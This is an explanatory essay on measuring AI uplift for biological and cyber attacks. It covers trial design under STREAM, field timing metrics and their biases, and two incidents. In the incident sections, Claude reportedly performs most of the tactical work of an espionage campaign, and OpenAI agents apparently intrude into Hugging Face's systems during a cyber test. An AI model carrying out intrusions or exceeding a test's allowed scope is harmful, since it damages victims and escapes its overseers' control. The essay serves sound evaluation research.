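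Published claims often concern only part of a project. Anthropic reports that its protein-design experts used Mythos 5 to speed up "aspects of the drug design process by around 10 times". If those aspects took 20% of a project's time, the whole project would be 1.2 times as fast; if they took half, 1.8 times. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found that researchers use AI heavily, but it helps them less in the laboratory.

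Faster planning can still matter. It might save a group most of a year of background reading, and a better plan might avoid several failed experiments. To show this, an evaluator has to follow the plan through to a finished result, or at least measure how often plans of that quality work.

### Recommendations from STREAM

Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, authors who include a human baseline should report both how long people had for the test and how long they actually spent on a typical question. In the standard's invented example, experts have eight hours for a test and average 7.5 minutes per question. Dividing the eight-hour limit by the AI's time would give a meaningless ratio.

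Researchers should also explain how they motivated participants. Careless experts produce an artificially low baseline, which makes the AI look more dangerous than it is. Poor motivation can distort completion times in either direction, because bored participants may work slowly or hand in a quick guess.

The standard mainly covers question-based tests. Its advice on uplift studies is preliminary and comes from interviews with people who have run them. Four of the interviewees' concerns affect measurements of time.

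Some researchers try to recreate the online resources of 2023 so that the control group's web searches don't return AI answers. Active Site blocked AI tools on the study's laptops and network, and gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to groups. Training everyone ensures that any biology learned in the lessons doesn't give the AI group an advantage.

**Incentives.** Attackers may be highly motivated and persistent, so STREAM suggests paying participants a fair hourly rate, with bonuses for reaching milestones. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the work. Bonuses encourage persistence, but they also give participants in the control group a reason to use AI secretly.

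**Power.** Researchers should state which effects their sample is large enough to detect. This depends on how many people succeed without AI, a number the trial's planners overestimated almost threefold. A larger pilot would give a better estimate.

**After-hours AI use.** In a study that lasts for weeks, participants can consult a chatbot at home. Active Site banned this for controls and banned home study for everyone. Four of the 76 controls admitted using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Unreported home study would also make the recorded labour times too short. An hour every weekday for eight weeks would add 40 hours to the 156 hours of sessions. Researchers should therefore ask about home study even in the AI group.

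The interviewees also raised a problem specific to laboratories, which is that one person can contaminate shared equipment and ruin other people's samples. In Active Site's trial, the two groups worked in separate spaces, so a contaminated machine could have delayed one group and not the other. Researchers can reduce this risk by logging equipment faults and having the groups swap rooms partway through.

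### Safe substitute tasks

Researchers can't ask novices to make a dangerous agent, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. The Los Alamos researchers consider it most important that the task stay safe even when an inexperienced person makes a mistake. But a harmless task may take a different amount of time from the real one, or benefit from AI to a different degree.

Active Site used unrelated materials for the different tasks, so participants couldn't combine their results into a complete project. This also removed a source of delay, because in a real sequence a fault in an early step may go unnoticed until a later one fails. If three consecutive steps take 5 days each, a fault from the first step that appears only in the third can waste 15 days instead of 5. Testing the tasks separately therefore probably underestimates both the time lost to failures and the time that good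 advice could save.

The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants didn't have to wait for deliveries. AI can't shorten that wait, so leaving it out makes the speed-up ratio too high. But AI might help someone set up a laboratory, and leaving out that work would make the ratio too low. The trial doesn't show which effect is larger.

A routine harmless task probably has plenty of online tutorials, so the internet group may do better on it than on obscure work. AI models may also know less about obscure work, so the effect on uplift is unclear. The effect of refusals is easier to predict. An ordinary chatbot will probably answer more questions about a harmless task than about a dangerous one, so a harmless substitute can exaggerate the help an attacker would get. Active Site largely avoided this problem by using models without safety classifiers.

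At Los Alamos, three of the five controls finished the task, which left little room for AI to raise the completion rate. The researchers suggest adding obstacles, such as less time or incomplete supplies, when a task is too easy. But fewer people finish harder tasks, which leaves fewer completion times for measuring speed. Researchers could compare times on an easy task and success rates on a harder one, as long as they don't combine the two results into one claim.

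Before the study, an experienced worker can also do the substitute task, as a technician did at Los Alamos. Recording the worker's hands-on time and waiting time separately gives an expert baseline for very little extra money. Independent specialists can then judge how the substitute differs from the work it represents. Some of their reasons may be too sensitive to publish. STREAM recommends giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement in the report.

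## Speed claims drawn from real attacks

Security companies also time real attacks, using the logs intruders leave and public records of software flaws. These measurements cover live networks, working defenders and attackers with real motives, which are hard to reproduce in trials. But nobody assigned the attackers to work with or without AI, so AI is only one of many possible causes of a change in the figures.

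### What each clock measures

| Measure | The clock starts | The clock stops | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | When the flaw, or a patch for it, becomes public | At the first known attack, exploit code or catalogue entry | Late publication of the flaw |
| Breakout time | When the intruder gets in | When the intruder moves to another system | The layout of the network |
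| Hand-off time | When the intruder gets in | When a second criminal group takes over | Agreements between the groups |
| Dwell time | When the intruder gets in | When somebody detects the intrusion | The quality of the defence |
| Action rate | At the start of a chosen period | At the end of that period | What counts as one action |

None of these is the time an attack takes to reach its goal.

Time to exploit shows how much warning defenders get, not how long attackers worked, since someone who strikes on the day of publication may have spent months preparing. It can also be negative. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, estimates a mean of −7 days (Kutscher, 2026), so attackers on average exploited a flaw a week before its patch came out. A negative time can't be used in a speed-up ratio.

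The median time for the group that breaks in to hand off access to a second group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a factor of at least 1,300. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group increasingly installing the second group's preferred tools during the original infection. Much of the work now happens before the hand-off, so the work itself didn't become 1,300 times faster. Kutscher also doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

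Median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes this largely to long-term espionage and North Korean IT worker cases, which had a median of 122 days, so the increase doesn't mean attackers slowed down. Dwell time also depends on who notices the intrusion, with a median of 9 days when the victim detected it and 25 when an outsider reported it, according to longform.social.

Breakout time is closer to a measure of attackers' speed. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. CrowdStrike's press release (2026) puts this drop in the same headline as an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks.

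The headline figures can't show whether AI explains the fall in average breakout time from 48 minutes to 29. If all other attacks still took 48 minutes, AI-enabled attacks would have to make up 40% of the total to bring the average down to 29, even if every one of them broke out instantly. An 89% rise could take AI-enabled attacks from 21% of the total to 40%, or from 1% to 2%.

### Why earlier attacks make a weak baseline

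Attacks from before AI are a flawed human baseline because the records of those attacks differ from today's in ways unrelated to attackers' speed.

All the field measures leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Even when investigators find an intrusion, they may not know when it began. Kutscher notes that many organisations keep logs for 90 days, while intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. If investigators drop cases with no known start, they leave out the longest intrusions.

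Record-keeping has changed too. The American cybersecurity agency CISA opened its catalogue of exploited flaws in November 2021, so a flaw published in 2018 can't have an entry until nearly three years after publication, however quickly attackers used it. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security-data company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) found that the number of recorded exploited flaws began rising in 2024, around the time WordPress security companies started registering plug-in flaws in large numbers. The later records contain a different mix of software than the earlier ones.

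Data on recently published flaws is also incomplete, which makes attackers look faster than they are. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in 2025. The median flaw had been public for 120 days, and 320 had been public for more than a year. A set of flaws published in the past year can't yet include any exploited that late. Removing those 320 brings the median below 32 days.

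Finally, attacks were already speeding up before AI. Criminals had automated tools and markets for exploits and stolen access long before they had AI agents. Suppose some stage of an attack took 64 hours in 2018 and the time was halving every two years without AI. By 2026 it would take 4 hours. If it actually takes 2, it is 32 times as fast as in 2018, but AI accounts for at most a factor of 2. This estimate assumes the old trend would have continued at the same rate, which nobody can observe directly.

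### The Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock is a website that tracks how soon attackers exploit flaws after publication. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* credits it to Sergej Epp, head of security at Sysdig. According to Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, the site covers only flaws with confirmed exploitation, roughly 1.5% of those published. It groups them by the year in their CVE number, the identifier a flaw receives in the main public catalogue, and counts the days from publication to the earliest sign of exploitation.

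| CVE year | Median days | Mean days, without extremes | Exploited on or before publication day | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 273 |
| 2020 | 231 | 487 | 23% | 359 |
| 2022 | 68 | 263 | 34% | 450 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | 505 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | 620 |
| 2025 | 0 | 21 | 54% | 483 |
| 2026 (part) | 0 | 2.4 | 68% | 44 |

Most of the 771 days probably passed before anyone attacked the flaw, or before anyone recorded an attack. The figure does not measure how long people worked on each exploit.

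The series also mixes different kinds of dates. For flaws published before 2022, when catalogue dates are scarce, the Clock fills gaps with dates from a collection of exploit code. In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026), who works on a competing commercial database, found that the site defines the interval in two ways. One definition runs from CVE publication to confirmed exploitation, and the other from public disclosure to when an exploit becomes available. The two can give very different intervals for the same flaw.

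Jericho also objects that a CVE often appears after the flaw has become public. Suppose a researcher describes a flaw on 1 March, attackers exploit it on 10 March and the CVE appears on 15 March. The attackers took nine days, but the Clock records −5 days and counts the flaw as a "zero-day", meaning one exploited on or before the day its CVE was published. Jericho's database has 89 zero-days for 2024, compared with 320 on the Clock. Some of that gap may arise because the Clock includes same-day exploitation.

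The latest falls in the median seem to result from incomplete data. Based on the table, attackers exploited about 298 of the 2024 flaws and about 261 of the 2025 flaws on or before publication day. The median still dropped to zero because the number of slower cases fell further, from about 322 to 222, and some of the slower exploits of 2025 flaws haven't happened yet.

Grouping the flaws by when attackers first exploited them gives a median of 120 days for 2025, compared with the Clock's 0, even though the Clock also draws on VulnCheck's catalogue. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) describes the 2025 pattern as "highly consistent with 2024". The median fell to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number of newly published flaws rose 45% on the previous six months, and more new flaws would lower the median even if attackers' speed stayed the same.

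In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) reproduces the Clock's series to argue that European product-security law wrongly assumes manufacturers have time to patch. He writes that the data "does not prove AI caused the tempo collapse". Most of the decline came between 2018 and 2023, before general-purpose AI hacking agents were in use. The median had already fallen elevenfold for 2022 flaws, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. His argument doesn't depend on the cause, because a manufacturer has no time to patch whether or not the attacker used AI.

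Mayoral-Vilches also checked the trend against the European Union's vulnerability database, where the median falls from 202 days for 2021 flaws to 5 days for 2023 flaws. However, 1,628 of the 1,632 European records also appear in CISA's catalogue. As he acknowledges, the check shows that the fall also appears when exploitation is dated differently, but it doesn't confirm the fall with independent data.

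The Clock is good evidence that attackers often exploit a flaw before defenders have had any warning. But it doesn't reliably show how much faster attackers have become, and it can't separate the effect of AI from other causes. Press coverage has nevertheless linked the speedup to AI, for example in Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI*.

### Anthropic's espionage report

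Anthropic's full report on the 2025 espionage campaign gives more numbers than the announcement, but most describe how people and AI divided the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the tempo, volume and pattern of activity, so the percentage isn't a share of the hours a human team would have needed. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

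The report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the systems behind it, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

Anthropic's only comparison with humans is that the work would have taken a team "vast amounts of time" and that people couldn't have matched the rate of requests. It first gave that rate as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Neither rate shows how quickly the attackers reached their goal. The attackers also relied on standard network scanners and password crackers, which work faster than a person can type even when a person runs them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report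 in *Sovereign by necessity?* that independent analysts considered the orchestration and volume of the attacks novel, rather than the tools, which were unsophisticated and mostly open source.

Calculating a speed-up for the first example requires knowing how long people would take to do the same work. Suppose a skilled team would need 8 hours of labour, with only one person working at a time, so the elapsed time would also be 8 hours. If the human review doesn't overlap with Claude's work, the speed-up in elapsed time is a factor of 1.9 to 7.7. In labour time, it is a factor of 48 to 240, because the only human work left is the review.

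These ratios still leave out failures. The campaign had about 30 targets, and Anthropic says a handful of the intrusions succeeded. If five succeeded and every attempt took the same human effort, each success took 12 to 60 minutes of human review, and the labour ratio falls to between 8 and 40. Counting the human team's failures would raise it again. The attackers also had to build their software and check Claude's claims, since it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Anthropic could fill some of these gaps by publishing Claude's times for every target, including the failures, but someone would still have to measure how long people take.

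Even with those figures, the campaign would be one unusual case. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic said that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had identified. An average over such cases would reflect how Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

### The timeline of the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI models carried out during a cyber test, has a more detailed public record. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July.

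The 17,600 actions averaged one every 22 seconds. Hugging Face also grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, which averaged one every 62 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) shows that most of the work happened in a single day. If all 17,600 actions had fallen on that day, the average would be one every 5 seconds. Rates calculated from the same log can therefore differ twelvefold, and none of them shows how many actions a person would have needed.

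The agent spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) instead says the agent spent this time in the system before the 17,600 actions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected the campaign's duration. Anyone who uses incident timings should record which version of the account they came from and check what the period covers.

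### Designs that could show causation

An incident-response company could pair intrusions that used AI with similar ones that didn't, and compare their breakout times. It could match them on date, the victims' defences, and the attacker attributes Zhang proposed, such as skill, money and organisation. But attackers choose whether to use AI, and those who do may differ in ways that investigators can't see.

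Investigators may also fail to recognise AI use. Siddik considers it an open question when they can use logs to tell an agent from a skilled person. Counting AI-assisted attacks as human ones would make the measured speed-up too small, as would hidden AI use in a trial's control group.

Detection can cause the opposite error. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. If defenders stop the slower AI intrusions before they spread, only the fast ones have a breakout time. The company should include the stopped intrusions as censored attempts.

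**AI use varies by attack stage.** If AI causes a speed-up, the stages where attackers use it most should speed up most. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They found that 67% had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a victim's network.

Suppose that over some period malware development becomes 2.5 times as fast and movement through networks becomes 1.25 times as fast. If both would have sped up equally without AI, and AI didn't help with movement, then AI made malware development twice as fast (2.5/1.25). Researchers can check the first assumption by seeing whether the two stages sped up together before AI was available, though later changes, such as new hand-off arrangements, could still make that assumption false.

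The larger difficulty is that attackers develop malware on their own computers, so victims' logs don't show when the work began. Breakout time is easier to measure. It fell by about 40% in a year, even though few of the banned accounts used Claude for that stage. This hints at causes other than AI, but the intruders CrowdStrike tracked may have used different models.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe how an American export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for everyone. Researchers could test whether attackers who had relied on those models slowed down more than attackers who hadn't. The timing was unrelated to any attacker's skill, which removes one source of bias. But attackers could switch to another model within hours, so finding no slowdown might mean only that the replacement worked as well.

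**Replaying an intrusion.** Researchers could rebuild a network from the records of a real attack, give human teams the attacker's starting position and goal, and time them. Randomly assigning teams to work with or without AI would also measure uplift. The Hugging Face intrusion is a good candidate because it has a detailed log, but the company would have to share private information about its systems.

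The teams would need to be unfamiliar with the published account, or they would already know how to get in. A rebuilt network also lacks the original staff and their reactions. Attacks that become famous have usually succeeded, so the AI's recorded time may come from a lucky run. Researchers can reduce that bias by running the AI on the rebuilt network many times and counting its failures, but they would also have to replay some failed attacks, which are harder to find because victims seldom investigate them.
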